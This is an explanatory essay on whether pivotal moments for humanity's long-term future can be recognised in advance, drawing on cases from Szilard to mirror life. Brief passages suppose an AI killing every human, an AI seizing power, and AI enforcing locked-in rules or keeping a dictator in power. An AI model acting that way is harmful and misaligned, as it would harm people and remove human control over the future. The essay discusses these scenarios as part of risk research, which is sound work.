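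The best use of resources may also be thousands of times better than almost any other, in which case a future without it is close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but point out that several groups may share the resources of space. If one group puts its 30% to the best use and the others waste theirs, the future achieves about 30% of its potential, so changing the groups' shares early on changes how much the future achieves.

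### What would have to last

Maxipok might still be good advice if the effects of everything short of an existential catastrophe fade. In the example of the world government, the 5% loss must affect at least a fifth of the future to cancel the 1% benefit. In a future of 10,000 centuries, that is 2,000 centuries. If the loss affects only the first tenth of the future, it totals 0.5%, and the government is the better choice.

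Ordinary institutions are far less durable. Suppose a constitution makes every century 5% better, the risk of extinction is 0.01% a century, and there is a 1% chance each century that somebody overturns the constitution. It would last about a hundred centuries on average, longer than any state in history, and be worth about 5v. If nobody could ever overturn it, it would be worth 500v. These values also depend on low existential risk. At a constant risk of 20% a century, even a permanent improvement of 5% is worth only 0.2v, because the whole future is worth 4v. Thorstad therefore suggests that his argument also counts against other ways of improving the distant future.

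MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways an arrangement could last far longer than past institutions. AI systems that enforced a constitution could store backups in many places and reload the originals to check that their goals had not drifted. Alternatively, groups might divide up the stars and hold their shares against much stronger attackers, because attackers would have to find and reach targets light years away, and defenders could threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, says, though, that trade could still change what happens in each territory.

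AI enforcement would last only if nobody could change the rules and the enforcers could handle thousands of centuries of events that their designers never imagined. Secure borders would keep a territory under the same group's control, but the values of the people inside could still change. Locking in those values would take something like AI enforcement as well.

A choice made now can have a permanent effect if its results last until something locks them in. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to stay for twenty more, and within those twenty acquires AI that can keep him in power for good. They therefore think that whether today's most powerful countries stay democratic could affect the future indefinitely. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but give no figure for either.

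They also point out an odd consequence of believing that only extinction has permanent effects. An AI that killed every human might continue the civilisation that humans began, so someone who held this belief would have little long-term reason to work on Ord's highest priority, giving AI the right goals. She should worry instead about disasters that would leave no successors.

One reader of Forethought's summary objected that people don't know how to reduce existential risk, since they can't agree whether to slow AI down or press ahead. Ignorance is also a problem for anyone who wants to lock in good values, because they would have to know which values are good. It is less of a problem for some of the measures MacAskill and Assadi propose, such as treaties that lapse unless governments renew them and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, because these would keep options open for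 people who may know more.

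## Whether a pivot can be recognised before it has passed

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued that nobody can know how significant an event is while it is happening. He imagined an "ideal chronicler" who knows everything up to the present and can analyse it without limit. Even this chronicler could not say how later historians would judge today's events, because that will depend on what happens afterwards. To grasp the importance of the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789, the chronicler would have had to foresee the rest of the French Revolution and how it would change people's ideas about sovereignty.

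Danto's argument counts against the claim that people can identify a pivot point beforehand, but less than it may seem to. A decision's leverage depends on how much the probability of catastrophe differs between its options, and people can sometimes estimate that without knowing how things will turn out. A surgeon can tell that an operation is the most dangerous hour of a patient's year without knowing anything about the rest of the patient's life. Danto's argument applies more strongly to events that become important only because of later inventions. When Martin Klaproth discovered uranium in 1789, no chronicler could have told him what people would do with it.

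### Two million diplomatic cables

In *Predicting History*, Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tested Danto's argument on 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of these, about one in 1,130, for the official record of American foreign policy. Their selection shows which cables looked important in hindsight. The researchers measured how important each cable looked at the time by scoring it on 22 details that its authors had attached, such as how secret it was and whether the president or the secretary of state needed to see it.

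The diplomats' judgement had some predictive value. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution, and the score was good at distinguishing cables that historians chose from those they left out. But historic cables were much harder to find among many ordinary ones. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the score achieved 0.86 with one ordinary cable for each historic one, 0.33 with fifty, and 0.05 in the full collection.

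The researchers also built a stand-in for the ideal chronicler, a machine-learning model that also used the text of the cables and was trained on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978. They then tried both methods on the about 322,000 cables from 1979, of which historians had chosen 168.

| Method | Cables it picked as historic | Picks that historians also chose | Historic cables it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
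| Importance at the time | 770 | 17 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 141 |

Picking at random would find a historic cable about once in 1,900 tries. The diplomats' markings did about 40 times better than that and the model about 260 times better, yet most of the picks were still wrong, and both methods missed more than four-fifths of the historic cables. Of the model's 173 wrong picks, 83 were about the same subjects as cables the historians chose, so not all of them were bad. The model's misses are more worrying. One of the historic cables it rated lowest was part of a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. It had been labelled as administrative, and the historians chose no other cable like it from those years.

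Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was substantively correct. The figures are a little more encouraging for pivot points, because someone with a list of a few dozen dangerous technologies faces a task closer to the easier tests, which had fifty ordinary cables for each historic one, than to the full collection. But somebody has to draw up that list, and a danger nobody has thought of is like the cable about gay staff.

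The study also covers ordinary diplomacy much better than unprecedented technology. The model was trained on six years of negotiations, wars and revolutions, then tested on a seventh year of the same kinds of events. A new technology has no earlier examples to train on. The historians also selected what mattered to American foreign policy, which is different from what changed the probability of an existential catastrophe.

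Most of the cables also describe events that were already under way. Diplomats saw that the Iranian Revolution was important once it had begun, but many people still regard it as an intelligence failure because officials did not see it coming. *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures* (Kern, Gustafson and Hansen, 2026) uses State Department cables to study the revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and challenges the usual assumption that officials always have warning signs before such a failure and ignore them. If this challenge is right, paying closer attention would not always have helped.

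### Szilard and the chain reaction

Individual cases are more informative about new technology. Each can be judged by which of the four grades of identification somebody reached: what kind of decision was coming, when it would come, who would make it, and which option was better.

Leo Szilard saw a possible pivot very early. He began to think about a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, the year Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed talk of using atomic energy as "moonshine". In 1934 he patented the idea, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret by warning that it might lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. By 1935 he also had a good idea of who would have to decide. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts his proposal that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries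 show their dangerous results only to one another. He predicted that most people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

The physicists who turned Szilard down had some good reasons. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. The Nuclear Museum notes that parts of the physics in his patent were wrong. The physicists also suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent, and they thought secrecy was foreign to science.

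Szilard gave up too. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he says he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. The letter is dated 21 December 1938. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Germany that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Szilard heard the news in January and sent a telegram cancelling his letter. He had thought about the chain reaction for five years, longer than anyone else, and still did not foresee the crucial discovery.

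Szilard then disagreed with Enrico Fermi about what to do. Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. So the two men best placed to judge knew what kind of decision they faced and who had to make it, but they disagreed about which option was better.

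Szilard's attempt to keep the physics secret nearly succeeded. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, raising the idea of secrecy and promising a cable if the Americans settled on it. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's group published its finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. The Americans held back their own similar results, won the support of leading British physicists and sent Paris a proposal for a pact. Joliot refused. He disliked secrecy in principle, and he believed an American news agency had already revealed the main result, although its report described a different, harmless effect. As far as the French could tell, only two refugees on the edge of American physics were behind the pact. In April Joliot's group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments.

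A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Szilard withheld a paper he had written on reactors, and the head of physics at Columbia University asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon was suitable for building one. German physicists later got that measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. In June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit used his place on a committee of the National Academy of Sciences to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks, American physicists had stopped publishing sensitive results.

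Katja Grace studied how much difference Szilard made, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found that he had probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard also drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee in response. Grace found no sign that this committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme, although Physics World says that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Weart supports Grace, reporting that the committee was still doing almost nothing in April 1940.

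Investigating a danger years ahead may also bring it closer. Physics World reports that Szilard was later glad he had not started searching for the chain reaction in Britain, because if he had, Germany might have got the bomb first.

Most physicists recognised much less than Szilard, even after the discovery of fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found that in 1939 the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge, but few people thought hard about what it would mean. Nuclear physicists supposed that the next generation would build it, if anyone did. Their reasoning was sound for the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Hardly anyone had considered separating the rare form of uranium that works in a bomb, and nobody had yet made plutonium. American scientists built bombs from both materials within six years.

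Early recognition didn't give Szilard much say over how governments used the bomb. In the spring of 1945 he took his arguments to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report arguing that Szilard and other scientists failed to influence such decisions because they were not the people making them. He accepts a weaker claim, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with.

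### The submarine B-59

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. From then on, he and his advisers knew what kind of decision they faced and that he and Nikita Khrushchev would have to make it within days. Several advisers wanted to bomb the missile sites or invade, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Former Soviet officials confirmed this only about thirty years later.

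The most dangerous decision of the Cuban missile crisis may have been one that nobody in Washington knew about. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the air on board was hot and foul. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to get the torpedo ready. In Orlov's account, a senior officer named Vasili Arkhipov helped calm him. Other Soviet veterans have disputed parts of the story.

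The men on the submarine therefore knew what the decision was and that it was theirs to make, but they had only minutes to think and didn't know whether their country was at war. Kennedy knew that he was living through a pivotal period, but that gave him no influence over the decision on B-59. Sixty years later, nobody can say how much leverage that decision had, because nobody knows whether one nuclear torpedo would have started a general war, or whether such a war would have been an existential catastrophe.

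People had been thinking about nuclear war for more than fifteen years by then, but only some of their work could have helped B-59. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of their signals to submarines, which the captains later said they never received. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in 1963, but it would not have reached a submarine out of contact. A rule that no officer may fire a nuclear weapon alone would have been more useful, and a navy can adopt one without foreseeing any particular crisis.

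### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that bacteria with new genes might escape and cause disease, and in 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

The Asilomar scientists knew what kind of decision they faced, when they had to make it and who would make it. This took less foresight than it might seem, because they were warning about their own experiments, which some of them could have done within months. In a second case study for MIRI, Grace asked whether Asilomar deserved its reputation as a success. MIRI's *New report* (2015) on that study says that the dangers that prompted the meeting turned out to be "effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether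 the scientists should have known this at the time.

The disagreement matters because a precaution may have been sensible even if the danger turns out not to exist. If there was a small but real chance of an epidemic in 1975, it was worth waiting some months to find out more. But if the evidence available then already showed that the bacteria were harmless, the scientists frightened the public needlessly.

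Asilomar still had lasting effects. Grace found that it appears to have improved general laboratory safety, and that it plausibly averted regulation and helped scientists stay on good terms with the public. ORF Middle East credits it with influencing the research rules of the US National Institutes of Health and the biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide. Grace leaves open whether it was good to keep governments out.

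The biologists at Asilomar changed far more than Szilard did, despite having far less warning. They were deciding about their own work, and they were respected members of a small field. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists several things that make self-restraint more likely, including a small field, support from scientists with good credentials, support from gatekeepers such as journals, and fear that governments will otherwise step in. Szilard had no job in 1939, when he tried to persuade physicists to withhold their fission results. Breit had the support of the Academy and the journals, and he got physicists to withhold their results within weeks.

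### Mirror life

Many of the molecules that make up living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but on 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called in the journal *Science* for researchers not to try. The group included two Nobel laureates and backed its warning with a 299-page report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

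The group reasons that immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance and spread with few natural enemies. Boing Boing's *Here's a great new thing to worry about* (2024) quotes the scientists as saying they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They estimate that the ability to make such a bacterium is at least ten years away.

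The warning reached more of the four grades than Szilard's did, and sooner. It identified the kind of decision precisely and gave a rough earliest date. It also came from many of the people who would otherwise have done the work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the group had once regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds because of their own analysis. According to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, enthusiasm faded when synthetic biologists began to discuss the goal with scientists in other fields.

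*Зеркальная жизнь — очень плохая идея* ("Mirror life is a very bad idea"), a Russian-language article in the magazine Focus, traces the first warning to 1992. Someone therefore recognised the general danger 32 years before the group of 38 spoke up, and in between some biologists set out to create mirror life. In 1992 there was little to decide, because the technology was still too remote.

Institutions responded quickly to the second warning. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and in Manchester later that year. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not fund work aimed at mirror organisms. In October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary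 commitments, which could prepare the way for governments to act. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists who wrote the warning believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

In 2026 larger organisations took up the subject of mirror life. The World Health Organization published questions and answers about it in February. In March the UN's scientific advisers judged that researchers were getting closer to making it and, as Science Focus reports, pointed to mirror enzymes and other parts that laboratories have already built. The research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to ensure that nobody ever creates it, and specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* says that Presidents Trump and Xi were supposed to discuss a ban when they met in September, and presents a joint agreement as still possible.

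Scientists mostly agree that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they are still debating how to treat the earlier steps. Mirror molecules could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could help produce these molecules, but it would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell.

It is also uncertain how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government advisers think its reversed structure might hide it from the immune system but also make it less able to infect ordinary cells. After the Asilomar conference, scientists went ahead with the experiments and learned that they were safe. But if everyone follows the advice on mirror life, nobody will make a mirror bacterium, so we may never learn whether the advice prevented a catastrophe.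 The advice has already changed what scientists work on and what funders pay for.

### Warnings that people forget

These cases are famous, which makes early warnings look more reliable than they are. People remember warnings that came true or that important people acted on, and they forget most of the others. Grace chose Szilard and Asilomar because people cite them as successes. The Center on Long-Term Risk searched for cases of self-governance that resemble AI development and found only six, including these two.

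Suppose that two in every hundred new technologies are very dangerous, and that experts warn about both and about ten of the harmless ones. Then one warning in six is right. If people later remember both correct warnings but only one of the ten false alarms, two warnings in three will seem to have been right. A one in six chance of a catastrophe would still justify a good deal of research, but it is a much weaker reason to ban the technology.

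A fair success rate for warnings has to include the forgotten ones. Badash and colleagues came close to this for atomic energy by collecting what scientists said about it from the discovery of radioactivity onwards. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the Earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator. That year Rutherford joked that a wave of atomic disintegration might pass through all matter and turn the planet into helium. In 1905 Pierre Curie worried about radium in the hands of criminals. In 1922 Francis Aston mentioned the possibility that all the water on Earth might explode at once, though he thought it too remote to take seriously. There were false hopes too, such as the claim that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world.

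Soddy was right that atoms hold an enormous amount of energy and that people might one day use it as an explosive. But he knew of no way to release it, and neither did anyone else for another thirty-five years, so a government that took him seriously in 1903 could have done very little. Rutherford knew more than anyone about why the known methods failed, and this made him too confident that no other method would appear.

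Warnings that give dates can also be false alarms. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a small fraction of that number, partly because new varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests. Ehrlich had good data on population growth but misjudged how much food farmers would be able to grow.

Researchers have little systematic evidence about forecasts that look ten or more years ahead, because they have to wait so long to check them. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting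 which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage in the short run.

The difference may arise because a nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors, enrichment plants and trained staff, which a specialist can learn to look for, whereas borders can change within months when a government collapses. If so, long-range warnings should be most reliable for technologies that need a long series of visible steps. Mirror life seems to be one, because somebody has to build mirror enzymes and a mirror ribosome before building a cell. The atomic bomb seemed to be one too, until an experiment in Berlin removed the step that Szilard had failed to complete for five years.

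## How new the concepts are, and why conclusions keep reversing

Bostrom's remark that people are "barely just beginning" to be able to think about pivot points is partly a historical claim that one can check. The historian of ideas Moynihan (2020) argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that nobody could have conceived of human extinction until a few centuries ago. People have always told stories about the end of the world, but in those stories a god passes judgement, souls live on elsewhere, or the world begins again. Extinction in the modern sense means that people disappear for good and the universe continues without them.

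### A species that could not die out

Ancient philosophers had an argument that permanent extinction was impossible, which Moynihan explains in the 80,000 Hours interview *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. They assumed the "principle of plenitude", the idea that whatever can happen does happen sooner or later. If the past is infinite and species can vanish for ever, they would have vanished already. But the world is full of species, so Aristotle concluded that they must be imperishable. By the same reasoning, humanity would exist again after any gap, however long, because its existence now shows that it is possible. Anyone who believed this had no reason to ask how to prevent humanity's permanent extinction.

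*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) gives four reasons why the idea of human extinction came so late. Most naturalists denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier showed that huge bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Until Darwin, most scientists thought that humans stood apart from the rest of nature. Religion supplied the accepted account of humanity's fate. And until the second half of the twentieth century, the only thing scientists agreed could kill everyone was the eventual running down of the universe.

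People were even slower to accept that the loss would be permanent. In 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out that the small chance of a comet striking the Earth adds up over long periods, but he expected civilisation to rise again afterwards. Moynihan reports that many people still thought in 1918 that humanlike beings would inevitably evolve again. Biologists began to insist only in the 1960s that such beings need not evolve on other planets. If humanlike beings were bound to evolve somewhere, human extinction would be terrible for the people who died but would make little difference to the universe.

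People also needed a way to estimate the probability of events that had never happened, such as human extinction, where there are no past cases to count as there are with throws of the dice. Thomas Bayes's work on probability, published in 1763, gave rules for reasoning about events before any trials, and ten years later Joseph Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting the Earth. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* credits Bayes with preparing the way for the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. Ord's estimate of one in six is a degree of belief in this sense.

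These dates are rough. Moynihan compares himself to a palaeontologist, who should never assume that the oldest known fossil was the first of its kind. He says his account would be in trouble if someone found a text from 300 BC with as much insight and detail about humanity's future as Ord's work, and admits that this is a generous test. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, criticizes Moynihan's book on the subject for never using the word "eugenics", and Beard and Torres say that some early books on environmental collapse were full of racial prejudice. The omission is a serious gap in an account of why people began to care about the future of the species, but it does not show that the idea of extinction is older than Moynihan claims.

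### New questions since 1984

People did not need recent philosophy to oppose human extinction. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called it the greatest of conceivable crimes in 1874. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and the Pugwash conferences on disarmament began two years later. But these early opponents lacked a way to compare catastrophes and decide which deserved the most effort.

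In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked how much worse it would be for a nuclear war to kill everyone than to kill 99% of people. Unlike most people, he thought this difference was greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, because only killing everyone prevents all later generations from existing. Judging how much that loss matters requires a theory about people who will exist only if we make certain choices. Parfit admitted that he had failed to find one, though he believed that others could succeed.

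The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) asked what our place in history implies about how long history will last. Beard and Torres call it the most detailed defence of the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter had devised earlier. Suppose that 100 billion people have been born. If 200 billion people will ever live, half of them are among the first 100 billion, compared with one in a thousand if the total is 100 trillion. Being among the first 100 billion is therefore 500 times as likely if the total is 200 billion. Someone who reasons as a random member of humanity, and starts out thinking the two totals equally likely, should end up about 99.8% sure of the smaller one. Many people, including MacAskill, reject this reasoning, but nobody could dispute it until someone had thought of treating a person's place in history as evidence.

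In 2002 Bostrom put extinction in the same category as futures in which people survive but lose their potential. He divided the category into "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out suddenly; "crunches", in which people survive but never develop much further; "shrieks", in which an advanced civilisation achieves only a narrow part of what would be desirable; and "whimpers", in which one gradually loses everything of value. Earlier writers had mostly studied one danger at a time. A single category let people ask how large the total risk is and whether reducing one danger increases another. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter on Bostrom's paper, objects that he set the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that disasters causing mass suffering do not qualify. That is a fair complaint about what the category leaves out, but a lower bar would have made it harder to ask specifically about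 permanent losses.

Beard and Torres trace existential risk studies as a unified field to this paper, and describe three overlapping waves of research. The first grew out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Its researchers asked what humanity would lose if that never happened. The second came with effective altruism after 2009. Effective altruists compared problems by how important, tractable and neglected they were, to find where extra money would do the most good. Researchers in the third wave focus less on what triggers disasters and more on why societies are vulnerable to them.

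The field was therefore twelve years old when Bostrom gave his talk. He was right that people had only recently begun to compare existential risks systematically, but scientists had been warning of human extinction, and trying to prevent it, for at least sixty years.

### Seven verdicts on nanotechnology

Apart from voting, Bostrom's main example of a deliberation ladder is whether to fund nanotechnology, which he thought might one day produce tiny self-copying machines. Parts of the example come from Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The table shows how each added fact changes the verdict.

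| Fact or argument added | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology could bring better medicine, manufacturing and clean energy | Fund it |
| Armies or terrorists could use it to make weapons that threaten everyone | Do not fund it |
| Somebody will develop it anyway, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it | Fund it |
| Responsible people are already ahead, so more money would only leave less time to prepare | Do not add funding |
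| Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way | Start a huge project at once |
| Superintelligence or universal surveillance could remove the danger if it came first | Oppose extra funding |
| Opposition would alienate scientists, and a small group can hardly change national funding | Do not oppose it; befriend the researchers and help to add safeguards |

The case for starting at once is the least obvious. An early project starts from less advanced science, so it takes longer. Suppose a project begun in 2015 would take thirty years and one begun in 2030 would take twenty. The early project would finish in 2045, five years before the late one. But if people prepare only while a project is running, the early project gives them thirty years to prepare instead of twenty.

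The argument about superintelligence assumes that, unless civilisation collapses, people will eventually develop every generally useful technology, so they can change only the order in which the technologies arrive. Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology a 5% risk. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 14.5%. If superintelligence comes first, and a good outcome removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total is 10%.

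The last step shows only that a small group would gain little by campaigning against more money for nanotechnology, not that the money would be good. Bostrom still thought that the group might try to slow the work down a little, and he saw no reason to think that the reasoning ended there.

### What frequent reversals are evidence of

Two of Bostrom's four reasons for expecting reversals, the lack of feedback and the difficulty of defining the goal, don't depend on being at an early stage, so more time may not solve either problem. People near a pivot have new subjects to think about, but that doesn't imply they will ever finish thinking about them. Only his fourth reason suggests that reversals will become rarer. He said that people had recently discovered "key exploration tools" and had not yet "run the course" with them. Similarly, a new telescope produces many discoveries at first and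 fewer later, because astronomers see the brightest objects first.

Bostrom did not say which tools he meant, but obvious candidates are the doomsday argument, the category of existential risk and Parfit's work on future people. Parfit had drawn conclusions from facts whose moral importance others had overlooked, such as the fact that our choices affect who will be born. He expected more such discoveries, perhaps many more.

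In a simple model, reversals become rarer as considerations accumulate. Each consideration adds or subtracts a random amount, drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, and the verdict depends on whether the running total is positive or negative. The second consideration has a one in four chance of reversing the first verdict. The seventh has about a one in eight chance of causing a reversal, and the hundred-and-first about one in thirty, because it has much more to outweigh. If this model is right, frequent reversals are a sign that people have found only a small share of what matters.

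But new considerations may keep getting bigger. If each is typically twice as large as the one before, the chance of a reversal stays at about one in three forever, and the question has no stable answer. Some of Bostrom's examples grow this way. Insects are so numerous that, if they can feel, our effects on them might outweigh our effects on people. If processes inside AI systems turn out to have moral status, there may one day be enough of them to outweigh everything else.

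In either version of the model, six reversals in a row, like those in the nanotechnology ladder, would happen less than once in a hundred attempts. Bostrom was illustrating a phenomenon, so he presumably chose considerations that changed the answer and left out those that strengthened it. The length of such a ladder is therefore weak evidence of how often careful people change their minds.

The reversals may also come from an unreliable method. In the nanotechnology example, each new argument settles the matter, and nobody estimates how much it should count against the others. Someone who reasons like this will always agree with the last argument they heard. An unreliable method should also lead different people to different answers. Bostrom reported that his research group had many views on whether to fund whole brain emulation (copying a brain into software), and that people who had thought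 hard about economic growth disagreed about whether more of it would be good. These disagreements suggest the method is unreliable, though people can also disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently.

### Whether it is still early in 2026

If reversals are becoming rarer, the considerations proposed since 2014 should have changed fewer priorities than earlier ones did. Several of them challenge the goal of reducing existential risk. Researchers who worry about "s-risks", futures with far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth, think that helping civilisation survive could do harm if it then spreads suffering through space. Bostrom had acknowledged in the talk that fear of a hellish future might justify accepting slightly more existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes his rule of maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Thorstad's argument could lead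 altruists to give their money to the poor instead of spending it on reducing risk, and MacAskill's could lead them to save it for later.

Others keep the same goal but redirect effort within it. In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value. This definition included risks they thought Bostrom's had missed, but it is a correction rather than a reversal. Bostrom's urn of inventions is more radical, because it turns mass surveillance from an obvious evil into a possible safeguard. *Gradual Disempowerment* moves attention from the moment an AI seizes power to the years in which people hand power over. Third-wave researchers have revived interest in climate change and damage to ecosystems, which the first wave mostly neglected.

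These ideas would overturn priorities if people accepted them, but most remain in dispute. Beard and Torres describe the focus on suffering as a minority position within effective altruism. The ranking of dangers seems to have changed more before 2014 than since. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the causes of sudden extinction by rough probability, as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, the possibility that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down third, and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. By 2014 superintelligence was his main example of a pivot. It is also the largest risk in Ord's 2020 estimates, reproduced by Hear This Idea, where nanotechnology has no separate entry. MacAskill and Moorhouse still put AI at the centre in 2025.

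A stable ranking could mean that people are getting closer to the right answer, or that they have built careers and institutes around the current one. Beard and Torres worry that some researchers may have kept criticisms of effective altruism to themselves for fear of losing funding. The inquiry looks much less early than it did in 2014 on which technology to worry about, but it still looks early on what to aim for, since no one has found the theory Parfit was looking for and even Bostrom's rule of thumb is in dispute.

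### When nobody can tell help from harm

Bostrom illustrated how far the uncertainty goes with a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that her colleagues no longer have to type in every address. The list takes almost no effort to set up and saves everybody time. But its main long-run effect may be to speed up AI slightly, so she may have made the world worse in expectation. He was equally unsure whether it is good to prevent disasters that fall short of existential catastrophe, because a smaller disaster might prompt people to build better safeguards against a larger one.

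Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Some ignorance about the distant future doesn't harm our plans. Leaving home five minutes late might change who meets whom and lead to the birth of a dictator, but it might equally prevent one, so the possibilities cancel out. Hilary Greaves, who founded the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, argues that many important choices are different, because there are real reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Economic growth, for example, may bring dangerous inventions sooner, but it may also make people willing to pay more for safety.

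Mogensen develops the problem using ranges of probabilities. Suppose a policy will certainly save one life now, and its long-run effect will be either a thousand lives saved or a thousand lost. If the chance of the good effect is exactly 50%, the long-run effects cancel out and the policy's expected value is one life saved. If the evidence only supports a range of 40% to 60%, the expected value ranges from a loss of 199 lives to a gain of 201. Under the rule Mogensen considers, a person may choose any option unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. She may therefore adopt or reject the policy, even though it would certainly save one life now.

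Undiscovered crucial considerations make this worse, because any range we give should allow for arguments nobody has thought of yet. The same problem applies to early thinking, since a warning about mirror bacteria might persuade scientists not to make them, or it might give the idea to someone who wants to kill people.

Cluelessness is not a reason to do nothing, since doing nothing has unknown long-run effects too. Cluelessness also arises only when the range of expected effects includes both good and bad ones. If the chance of a good effect in Mogensen's case were between 55% and 65%, the policy would be worth between 101 and 301 lives, and anyone trying to save lives should adopt it.

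Bostrom wanted to find aims like that, which he called signposts. It is easy to check one's actions against a good signpost, and people have strong reasons to want more or less of it. "Maximise expected value" isn't a good signpost because it doesn't help anyone choose between particular actions. "Maximise the number of people in this room" is easy to follow, but nobody knows whether it would do any good. His tentative list included more international peace, faster work on controlling AI, and a lead of several years for the first team to build advanced AI, so that it would have time to slow down near the end.

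He compared this to how a chess program chooses a move. The program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it looks perhaps a dozen moves ahead and scores each position by features such as the number of pieces left and the safety of the king. Chess players have tested those features in a huge number of finished games, but nobody has tested signposts this way, because nobody has seen how even one long future turns out.

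### Bostrom's remedies

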